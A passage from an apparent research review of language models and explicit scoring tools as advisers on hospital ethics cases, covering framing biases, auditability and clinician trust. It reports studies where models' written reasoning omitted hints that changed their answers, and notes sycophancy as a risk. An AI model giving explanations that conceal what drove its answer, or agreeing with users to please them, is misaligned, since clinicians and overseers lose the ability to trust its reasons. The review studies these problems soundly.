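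Researchers compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with people. In one experiment, they took dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked both whether to take each action and whether not to. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. The models tended to say no either way. The doctor could therefore be advised to stop ventilation when asking whether to continue it, and to continue it when asking whether to stop.

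The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. In a hospital, this bias could favour continuing a patient's current treatment.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a further experiment on where these biases come from. The researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version trained as a chatbot, but not in the version trained only to predict text. The training that makes a model polite and helpful may therefore have caused the biases.

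The problem persists in newer models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models in 23 configurations on 20 moral dilemmas, using about 1.35 million prompts. Each configuration showed at least one bias towards a particular word, label, position on the page or kind of verdict. These biases were largest when the model was close to undecided, as it would be in most cases that ethics consultants see, and almost disappeared when it clearly favoured one side.

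Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off had the largest bias, 0.91 towards "no" on a scale where 1 is the maximum, although this estimate is based on incomplete data. With reasoning switched on, the bias fell to about 0.2. The same model had answered each yes-or-no question from Mitsuyama and colleagues the same way every time. Some of those answers may have reflected a preference for one word, but the researchers asked each question in only one direction, so their results can't show this.

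OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased when Huang reversed yes-or-no questions. But when the answers were labelled A and B, it leaned towards whichever one endorsed the proposal (0.42 on the same scale with reasoning off). A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this leaning in the yes-or-no format.

The labels and order of options can also distort estimates of moral weights. Oh and Demberg (*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, 2025) found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral choices. In Gandhi and Balas's experiment, the model picked the first patient on the list 77% of the time. Chandak and colleagues randomised which option came first in each case, but kept that order for all ten repeats. A preference for the first option would therefore have looked like a consistent moral judgement.

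Open questions avoid some of these problems. Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. In 97.5% of the replies, both classifiers found a clear decision, and they never disagreed about which option the reply favoured. These decisions matched the models' ratings of each option fairly well. A clinician would therefore do better to describe the case and ask what to do than to ask a yes-or-no question.

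None of these experiments tested what happens when the user gives an opinion. Mitsuyama and colleagues mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, as a risk. Sycophancy could matter a lot in hospitals, since a doctor who asks for advice often reveals what she already thinks. If the model agrees with her, she may mistake its agreement for independent support. Researchers could test this by adding "I think we should transfuse" to one copy of a case and "I think we should respect her refusal" to another.

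### One adviser for every patient

Chandak and colleagues worry that a health system might adopt a single model and so apply one set of moral priorities to every patient. They call this a "deployment monoculture". At present, patients can see doctors with different values, and some can ask for a second opinion. The researchers found that the 12 models' implied weights varied about as much as the physicians' did, but a patient whose hospital uses one model wouldn't benefit from that variety.

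Variety among doctors is not always good for patients, though. Suppose that 60% of patients with some condition want comfort care and 40% want further treatment, and that advisers ignore these wishes. A model that always recommends comfort care would suit 60% of patients. Doctors who recommend comfort care 60% of the time, regardless of the patient, would suit only 52%:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

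Relying on a single model is riskier, however. If it always recommended further treatment, its advice would suit only 40% of patients and be wrong for the rest for the same reason. Disagreement among doctors helps when patients can find a doctor who shares their values or when a colleague notices a mistake, but it doesn't help an unconscious patient whose treatment depends on who is on duty.

Chandak and colleagues discuss using a panel of several models as a remedy. Someone would still have to choose the models and decide how to count their votes, and both are moral decisions. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can meet every reasonable standard of fairness. The theorem applies only when there are at least three options, so a simple majority vote would avoid the problem in their two-option cases, but real consultations often have more options. A panel that reported only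 its majority verdict would also be one more adviser with fixed priorities. In the study by Mitsuyama and colleagues, the five models split three to two in 8 of 59 cases. Reporting the split would be more useful than reporting only the verdict, because it would at least warn a doctor that the answer was uncertain.

Chandak and colleagues' preferred remedy is steering, which means adjusting a model to each patient's values. Steering fits medical ethics better than a panel does, because a competent patient's own priorities should count for more than an adviser's. METHAD's slider for length versus quality of life is a simple form of steering. A language model might need only a sentence about what the patient values, but it would have to give that sentence enough weight. The researchers did not test steering, and they cite earlier research suggesting that instructions often fail to override a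 model's trained priorities. In their own experiment with reversed values, most answers stayed the same, which also gives some reason to doubt that steering would work.

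## Finding out why a tool gave its advice

Suppose a chatbot advises against transfusing the woman with the bleeding ulcer and writes that a patient with capacity has refused. A reviewer might ask what produced this advice, whether her refusal was really the reason for it, and whether a refusal is a good enough reason to let her die. These questions need different evidence. For example, an ethicist could approve of the chatbot's reasoning about autonomy even if the chatbot would have given the same advice for a patient who had consented.

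Anyone can find out what produced an explicit tool's advice by repeating the calculation, which is the tool's only reason for the advice. A language model gives reasons that a reader can judge on their merits, but the text doesn't show whether they are the real ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about medical benchmarks. A checklist like the one Hong and colleagues used for ethics cases can verify what a model states, but finding out why the model stated it takes an experiment. With either kind of tool, showing that the reasons are good takes moral argument.

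### What the weights reveal

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) adds 1, and being over 65 adds 0.5. A clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points see a cardiologist the same day. A 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result brings her to 2.5. Staff can say exactly what changed the decision and what would reverse it. When a doctor in the story asks a chatbot what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The dialogue is invented, so it illustrates the advantage of a readable formula but isn't evidence about real chatbots.

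The example also shows how a label can mislead, although Pafla and colleagues don't discuss this. While the blood test is pending, the nurse enters 0 for "troponin elevated", which is also the entry for a normal result. Someone who reads the record later can't tell whether the result was normal or still pending. A tool for ethical advice would have the same flaw if "no known refusal" could mean either that the patient agreed or that nobody had asked her.

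Another problem with learning weights from examples is that very different weights can fit the same examples. Meier notes that in the vast majority of METHAD's training cases, the patient's wishes and the medical benefits supported the same decision. The table uses invented cases and the earlier two-input formula (a × wish + b × benefit) to show what can result. A positive score means "treat".

| Case | Wish | Benefit | Score if a = 3, b = 1 | Score if a = 1, b = 3 |
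|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a helpful treatment | 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Mildly favours a helpful treatment | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Refuses a harmful treatment | −1 | −0.6 | −3.6 | −2.8 |
| Refuses a very helpful treatment | −1 | 0.9 | −2.1 | 1.7 |

Both sets of weights give the right answer in the first three cases. A program trained only on those cases could end up with either set, and one of them would recommend treating the last patient against her will. So an auditor who finds a 3 next to "wish" can't conclude that the ethicists who gave the training verdicts cared most about patients' wishes. Since repeated training can give METHAD different weights, its developers could train it many times and compare the results. If a weight changes a lot from one version to the next, the training cases don't determine its value.

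The names in the map are not fully reliable either. Training adjusts the links until the final output matches the ethicists' answers, without checking the value of the "autonomy" node. If patients with capacity in the casebooks also tend to be healthier, the link from capacity to autonomy may partly reflect their better prognosis. Meier and colleagues suggest comparing the strength and direction of the learned links with what ethicists expect. This would expose a link that runs the wrong way, but it would miss a link with a plausible size and a misleading name.

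### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer. A common test is to add something to the prompt that will sway the model, then check whether the model's explanation mentions that influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential 2023 version in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

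Later "reasoning models", which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, seemed to offer a better way to see why a model gave its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

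Young then ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 runs, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those runs. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, and model size did not predict them. A different method of judging the same runs gave an overall rate of 83%, so the numbers depend on what counts as an acknowledgement.

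Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 54% of those that cited a Stanford professor's opinion. The professor hints are the closest match to a hospital case, where the notes may record that a senior doctor thinks the patient lacks capacity.

A clinician who reads only the final answer learns even less. Young searched for keywords and found a mention of the hint in about 88% of the models' working but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword counts are crude because the working may just repeat the prompt, but the gap is so large that this matters little to someone who never sees the working.

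*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical version with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. When the prompt included a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these runs, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The hint was blunter than anything a doctor would normally write. A model might reasonably follow it as information from the user, but the explanation should still mention it.

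The same team also tested the models' stated reasons. Each model listed up to five steps of reasoning and quoted part of the question for each. When the researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time in the question and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 questions, in which deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23% of the time.

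A stated reason can be real and still fail this test, so these figures do not mean that 90% or 77% of the stated reasons were false. Suppose the woman with the ulcer has signed a card refusing blood, refused again this morning, and told her husband the same thing. All three facts are real reasons for the advice, but each would fail the test because deleting it alone should leave the advice unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound.

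Bolla and colleagues also found that deleting a concept the model had cited changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21% versus 40%), and that the more consistent a model's answers were, the less its cited concepts seemed to matter. They conclude that consistency is a misleading sign of sound reasoning. Part of this result comes from how they measured it, because a model that is unsure of its answer may switch after almost any edit, or after none, and every switch counts as evidence that the deleted concept mattered. One concept that passed the test in their worked example is DiGeorge syndrome, which was the model's own diagnosis. It does not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what they deleted.

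The hint experiments are more convincing, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer and could see that the explanation left it out. None of this work used hospital ethics cases. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which examines models' moral explanations, raises the same concern that a fluent justification may have played no part in producing the verdict. The problem could be harder to notice in ethics cases, since a swayed verdict on a real dilemma won't look like a wrong answer.

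### Changing one fact, and looking inside

A reviewer can test what influenced the advice, without relying on the explanation, by changing one fact in the case and asking again. If a chatbot cites the woman's refusal, the reviewer can submit the same notes with a patient who consents. A subtler test is to keep the refusal but replace her religious objection to transfusion with a secular one she has held just as long. If the advice changes, something about the religion was influencing it, whatever the explanation said. Each version needs several runs because answers vary by chance.

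This method works on any adviser, but it tests only the changes someone thinks to try. An auditor can try all 18 possible cases in MedEthEx, but twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations, and a page of clinical notes contains far more than twenty facts.

The reviewer could also ask the model which change to the case would reverse its advice, then make that change and check whether the advice reverses. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at naming edits that changed their answers. One way of prompting produced edits that looked more like human reasoning but changed the answer less often, so even a convincing edit needs to be tested. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that edits to clinical cases must also be ones that could happen to a real patient.

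Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a model while it works. One method trains a small program, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes could predict whether a model would use a hint before the model had written any reasoning. The probes were as accurate as a language model that read all of the reasoning afterwards. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites other work with probes in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

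A probe could in principle warn a hospital that a senior doctor's opinion had influenced the advice. It would need access to the model's internal numbers, which ChatGPT users do not have, and it would detect only what its builders had trained it to detect. Pafla and colleagues argue that the concepts researchers find inside a model may be ones they already had in mind. A label such as "respect for autonomy" for a pattern in the model therefore needs testing as much as the name on METHAD's node does.

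### When the model changes between audits

Young's test included DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models Anthropic had tested, and the model acknowledged the hints 75% of the time, compared with 39% in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judging was more generous, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. Nobody can tell from the results how much each of these contributed. A hospital would have the same difficulty explaining why a chatbot passed an audit in March and gave strange advice in June.

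Rewording the hospital's standing instructions can change the advice as much as a new model can. For each piece of advice, the hospital would need to record the exact version of the model, its settings, the full instructions, the notes it received, its reply and the date. If the hospital runs a downloaded model, it can keep a copy and run a disputed case through it again years later. A supplier may withdraw a model that it hosts, leaving the hospital with only the record. An explicit tool is much easier to preserve because, for example, METHAD's 54 weights would fit on one page.

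Rerunning a fixed set of cases after every update would catch large changes but could easily miss rare ones. If an update introduces a serious error in 2% of cases, a set of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing none of the affected cases (0.98^50).

Detailed logs help reviewers reconstruct what a tool did, but they don't make its stated reasons more reliable. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) presents ADEPT, a toolkit in which several language-model personas debate a dilemma and vote. ADEPT records every speech and the justification for every vote, and its developers demonstrated it on a case about rationing ventilators. A reviewer could read what each persona wrote but still not know whether those arguments determined the votes.

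### Letting a model read and a rule decide

Some designs, which engineers call "neuro-symbolic", try to combine the strengths of both kinds of tool. A language model extracts the facts from the notes, explicit rules or weights produce the verdict, and the model puts the result into words. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues reviewed medical systems that pair language models with explicit knowledge and wrote that the trade-offs of using them remain unclear (*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, 2026).

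*Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)* (Dutta Roy, 2025) proposes a four-step framework for ethics consultation. The system collects medical facts, the patient's preferences and the family's story, and looks for a similar past case. It then draws up "mattering maps" of what matters most to the patient and family, and weighs these against the four principles. Finally, it works through what might happen under each option. It could also draw on METHAD as one of several other sources of advice.

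Dutta Roy discusses two published cases, one about a severely ill man whose family wanted every treatment and one about conjoined twins. The paper describes what BAIA would consider in each case, but it does not report output from a running system or explain how BAIA would set the weights. Its claims that BAIA would reduce moral distress and make decisions more consistent are therefore predictions, and Dutta Roy says the next step is a trial on real cases. The paper also proposes that each report include the model's chain of reasoning as an explanation, but the hint experiments give reason to distrust such explanations.

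Farjami, Redondi and Valentino tested a running system in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026). They wrote 103 short arguments, 47 of them with patterns typical of ethical reasoning. In one, a severely confused patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The conclusion is that doctors ought to treat him, because a refusal without competence does not express an autonomous decision. A language model translates the argument into formal logic, and a proof checker tests whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with a logic of obligation and permission, produced a valid argument 78% of the time.

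The researchers supplied the conclusions, so this figure does not measure how often the advice was correct. The system had to find an explanation from which a given conclusion follows, and a model can do that by adding whatever premise is missing. In the fever case, one revision added that doctors ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treating no longer applies, which nearly restates the conclusion. The proof checker usefully shows every premise, but someone still has to decide whether to accept each one.

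The most informative test of the whole design comes from a filter for mental-health chatbots, which Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. A language model answers 16 questions about a user's message and the chatbot's reply, and a simple text search overrides one of its answers. The filter then applies rules settled by two trainee clinical psychologists to pass the reply, add a referral or block it. One rule requires a crisis number if the user may be suicidal. The team checked the rules on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

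They later revised the rules and reworded the questions to the model. On 500 borderline prompts, most of them probably harmless, the share of replies that the filter blocked rose from 6% to 16%. Because the system stores its facts separately from its rules, they could trace the increase almost entirely to how the model read the conversations. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes, while applying the old rules to the new facts produced 74 of the 80 blocked replies.

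The filter was easier to audit but not more accurate. It raised false crisis alarms in 39 of 81 conversations, compared with 23 when the same model judged the replies directly from the text of the rules. Lyu and colleagues say the filter is not ready for use and that nobody has tested whether its records help an independent auditor find errors.

### One misread note

Suppose a language model misreads the notes on the woman with the ulcer. The morning note says that she refuses all blood and knows she may die. In the afternoon, a nurse writes that the patient has talked to her sister and will now accept blood if nothing else can save her. The model reads both notes and fills in the three inputs of the toy tool from the start of this report, but it overlooks the change of mind, much as models overlooked changed facts in the Mount Sinai study.

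| Step | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a patient with capacity | 0 | 1 |
| Calculation | 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 − 5 × 0 = 2.5 | 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 − 5 × 1 = −2.5 |
| Output | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Advice | Transfuse | Do not transfuse |
| Reason in words | She accepts blood, and it would probably save her | She has capacity and refuses blood |

A reviewer of the misread case would see nothing wrong with the tool. Anyone can repeat the sum, the stated reason did determine the result, and most ethicists would agree that a competent refusal should outweigh the benefit. The woman may still die for lack of a transfusion she had agreed to. Only someone who compared the entry with the nurse's note, or asked the patient, would find the mistake.

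*CPUNeSy* (2026), which describes a similar system, warns that a model can misread a clinical note even when every later step passes verification. It recommends showing users the source evidence and telling them when the system has declined to answer. Here, the screen could show the sentence behind each entry and when it was written, so a doctor who knew about the afternoon conversation would notice the morning timestamp. The model's final paragraph also needs checking, because it might include a reason the calculation never used, such as the strength of her faith.

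The risk grows with the number of inputs. If a model read each of METHAD's twenty inputs correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all twenty right in about two thirds of cases (0.98^20). Many errors would not change the advice, but a mistake about refusal or capacity could reverse it.

Missing facts are harder to handle. When the model can't determine a fact, Lyu and colleagues' filter assumes the more dangerous possibility, which makes sense if the worst result is giving someone a crisis number they don't need. Neither assumption is safe for a transfusion, because wrongly assuming that the patient refused could kill her, and wrongly assuming that she consented could violate her deepest convictions. The system would have to ask a person. In the filter's test, a person would have had to review 431 of the 500 conversations, because each had an undetermined fact.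 A typical American ethics service has few enough cases for someone to check every entry, but that person would have to read the notes that the model was supposed to read for them.

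## Experiments and surveys on whether clinicians trust the advice

A reviewer who checks a model's work has to be willing to disagree with it. Researchers study this as "trust" but measure different things. Some ask people how good the advice is, some check whether it changes people's decisions, and a few check whether the people who followed it were right to do so.

Doctors who trust a tool less can make more correct decisions. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 settled cases and is right in 75 of them. Doctors who always follow it will be right 75 times. Doctors who follow 60 of the 75 good pieces of advice and only 5 of the 25 bad ones will be right 80 times. Most experiments on moral advice have measured ratings or changes of mind, and nearly all tested members of the public.

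### How people rate a model's advice

Several studies use "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania took 20 of these dilemmas, all from after the release of GPT-4. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style and had it answer the same readers.

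Three groups then judged the answers without knowing who had written them: 17 academics and members of the clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 MBA students, and 100 people recruited online. Some participants rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's answers averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). Others saw both answers and chose the more useful one. They picked GPT-4's answer 57% of the time overall, with 60% in the online group, 51% among the students and 55.5% among the experts.

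Meincke and colleagues overstate their result when they say it establishes that experts find the model's advice as valuable as a human expert's. Only six experts rated single answers, and only eleven made choices. Those choices are compatible with experts truly preferring GPT-4 anywhere from about 34% to 75% of the time. At least one dilemma, whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended, was also very different from those in intensive care.

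Dillion and colleagues (2025) got a clearer result from a larger group of lay people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column, and they rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's on almost every measure. Meincke and colleagues note that some of these columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training ended, so its training data could have included Appiah's answers.

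High ratings may have more to do with the writing than the advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates, again without knowing the source, and rated GPT-4's more highly. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. Terwiesch told Penn Today that Appiah similarly put his own near-defeat down to the AI's persuasiveness, and also to its having found a "cultural average". Terwiesch himself told Scientific American that GPT-4 had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah".

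This could bias a study that compares the two kinds of software. If METHAD returned 0.08 for the woman with the bleeding ulcer and a chatbot gave the same verdict in three well-written paragraphs, participants would probably rate the chatbot higher, even though its prose does nothing for the patient.

### Telling people that the advice comes from AI

The second part of the Pennsylvania study tested whether knowing the source of advice changes which advice people prefer. Its 642 participants were lay people recruited online, and each saw five of the 20 dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. A second group read both answers with their sources labelled and preferred the AI's 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same answers without labels and preferred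 the AI's 53.7% of the time.

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to AI advice shrinks once they see how good it is. But they asked the first group whose advice they would prefer to receive, and the other two groups which answer was more useful. As they acknowledge, some of the increase from 27% to 47% may be due to the different question. A person might well find the AI's answer more useful and still prefer to hear from a human.

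The comparison between labelled and unlabelled answers doesn't have this problem. Labelling reduced the share of people who preferred the AI's answers by about 7 percentage points, a small but real drop. The study's abstract describes the 46.3% who preferred Appiah's unlabelled answers as showing "algorithm aversion", but they couldn't have been averse to an algorithm they didn't know about.

In four of the dilemmas, people were less keen on the AI after reading its advice. In those cases, Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people who ask for advice do not always want an even-handed discussion. Many doctors who call an ethics service in Aachen seem to feel the same way.

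Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked 153 participants to guess whether short judgements, given with reasons, came from humans or from two older GPT-3.5 models. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed less with judgements they believed came from AI, whether or not they were right. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, however, they agreed more with the judgements that really came from AI.

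Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. Since participants gave both their guess and their opinion, disliking an answer could also have led someone to guess that a machine wrote it. The experiment with labels is better evidence of a penalty because the researchers controlled what people believed about who wrote each answer.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let users consider the arguments before telling them the source, though they worry that this might be manipulative. Withholding the source would also be unwise in a hospital, because a doctor who knows the advice came from a language model can ask the question the other way round or check whether the model has misread the notes.

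### Whether advice changes people's judgements

People can follow advice that they don't rate highly. The first evidence about chatbots came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes yes and sometimes no. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they then showed these answers to Americans who had to judge such a case. In one version, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

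In May 2023, the team ran a second experiment to test whether the chatbot's arguments accounted for its influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave every participant the advice but gave only half of them the reasons for it. In both experiments, they told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

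| Experiment | Source given | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with reasons | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| First, with reasons | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Second, with reasons | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Second, with reasons | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Second, without reasons | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
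| Second, without reasons | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

These effects are large for a few sentences of text, and they were no weaker when ChatGPT gave no reasons. Among people who followed its advice, those who had read its reasons rated the advice as more plausible (4.3 out of 6, versus 3.5 for those who had not), so the reasons seem to have improved the ratings without persuading more people to follow the advice. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma are glad of any advice that gets them out of it.

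They also conclude that naming ChatGPT made almost no difference. But the effect is smaller for ChatGPT in all three comparisons in the table, by 17, 14 and 5 points, which suggests a modest difference. The first gap narrowly missed statistical significance. A modestly smaller effect for AI would fit the Pennsylvania result, and most of the influence would remain.

Most participants did not notice that the advice had influenced them. In the first experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it, but only 67% thought this was true of the other participants. A hospital therefore can't find out how much a chatbot affects its doctors by asking them.

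The experiments probably overstate the effect on a typical user. The first counted only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who could correctly recall the advice and its source afterwards, and people who remember advice may be the ones it influenced. Participants also had nothing at stake and earned $1.25 for five minutes' work. A doctor who has cared for Jehovah's Witnesses for twenty years would presumably be harder to influence.

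Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, extended this work in two studies at Kanazawa University in Japan with a total of 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, but it had little effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People with a stronger fear of making mistakes were more easily influenced by both sources, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI. If the same is true of clinicians, a survey of their trust in AI would be a poor guide to who will follow its advice, and fear of making mistakes might be a better one.

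Repeated use could also change what users think when they are not using the tool. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, and the other argued for whatever produced the most overall well-being. After each conversation, participants gave their own verdict. The group with the rule-based chatbot then scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on a measure of rule-based thinking. Two weeks later, without the chatbot, the gap was still 0.53. Over the same period, the gap in utilitarian thinking fell from 0.98 to 0.73.

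Lyu, Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers. If the effect is real, it adds to the worry about every hospital using the same model, because a doctor's own judgement is a weaker check on the model's advice if a year of conversations with the model has shaped that judgement.

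### What clinicians say about AI in ethical decisions

The most relevant survey of clinicians comes from Germany. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) questioned 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists. They described a hypothetical program that would use an incapacitated patient's records to predict which treatment the patient would want. This is narrower than moral advice, because the program would estimate the patient's preference without weighing it against anything else.

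The doctors were hesitant about the program but did not reject it, and they thought more highly of human ethics services. About 82% had access to such a service, and 59% of those had used it. Of those without access, 92% wanted it. As benefits of the program, 122 doctors mentioned speed and 88 mentioned objectivity or less bias. The most common worry, raised by 146 doctors, was that decisions would become less human. Another 55 feared over-reliance, especially by inexperienced colleagues, and 46 feared wrong predictions. One doctor pointed out that patients are entitled to make irrational decisions, which a program might fail to predict.

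More than 70% of the doctors fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace the program's steps, which seems to favor explicit tools. But those who cared more about explanations were slightly less willing to accept the program (a correlation of −0.14) and somewhat more in favor of human ethics services (0.24). Perhaps they assumed that the program would be a black box. Or perhaps they wanted an explanation from a person, in which case publishing a list of weights would not persuade them.

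Other surveys cover AI in medicine more generally, and their results vary a lot. *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* found that 82% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia trusted AI recommendations at least somewhat, while 64% thought AI would always need human oversight. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 people in acute care, three quarters trusted AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care, where many ethical conflicts arise.

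*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany. Most found it acceptable to use language models for support, but one of them described the models as tools without morals and said of ethics, "that's what stays completely with us".

There seem to be no published figures on how many clinicians ask chatbots for moral advice, despite the title of the trade article *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, and no survey of clinical ethicists. Klugman, a bioethicist quoted in that article, compares an AI ethicist to "Dr. Google" and says it is no match for decades of experience, but one ethicist's opinion of a possible competitor is weak evidence.

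### Why clinicians follow or ignore human ethicists

Human ethicists have also had trouble getting clinicians to consult them. The San Diego survey, *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, received 295 responses from a hospital system where consultants were on call around the clock. Among staff who had never asked for a consultation, 41% of physicians said they had never felt the need, while nurses were more likely to say they did not know how to contact the service. In the same group, about 17% of nurses and 3% of physicians thought the senior doctor in charge would not agree with a consultation.

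Staff also disagreed about whether teams acted on the advice. Among those who had experienced a consultation, 93% of physicians but only 73% of nurses believed that the team had done so. One nurse wrote that "Ethics is powerless in the face of powerful surgeons". People who did not want to consult the service again complained of bad experiences, advice they disagreed with, differences in quality between consultants, and a lack of specific recommendations. Only about 10% of the physicians and 5.5% of the nurses replied, so the percentages may not represent the staff as a whole.

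In 2021, the sociologist Will Schupmann interviewed 31 ethicists in the United States, and Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* summarises what they said. Their influence depended on support from the hospital and on personal relationships with doctors. Those without clinical training had a harder time, and one usually asked a colleague with a clinical background to deliver the recommendations. Another did not take a concern to the chief medical officer because the doctor involved might never call the ethics service again. One department chair had told clinicians never to call it.

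*Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians' Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports a study of 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres, some of whom saw ethics committees as unhelpful and avoided them. *Perceived Benefits of Ethics Consultation Differ by Profession*, a survey of 842 employees at an American children's hospital, found that nurses and physicians valued consultations for different reasons.

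Software would remove some of these obstacles. A nurse can describe a case to a chatbot at three in the morning without the surgeon finding out, and the chatbot will be specific if she asks it to be. But she still has to persuade the surgeon. An ethicist with a good reputation and management's support can sometimes do that, but a chatbot printout might make the nurse's position worse. In most of these accounts, the people who want advice often lack the authority to act on it, and better advice would do little to change that.

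### Whether readable weights would earn trust

Supporters of explicit tools often assume that clinicians will trust advice more if they can see how the tool reached it. No published experiment appears to have tested this for moral advice by showing clinicians an explicit score, a language model's prose, or both. The nearest evidence comes from software for diagnosis and treatment, and much of it is self-reported by clinicians. In the acute-care survey, 79% said that understanding an AI's output increased their trust, and the same percentage saw over-reliance as a risk to patients.

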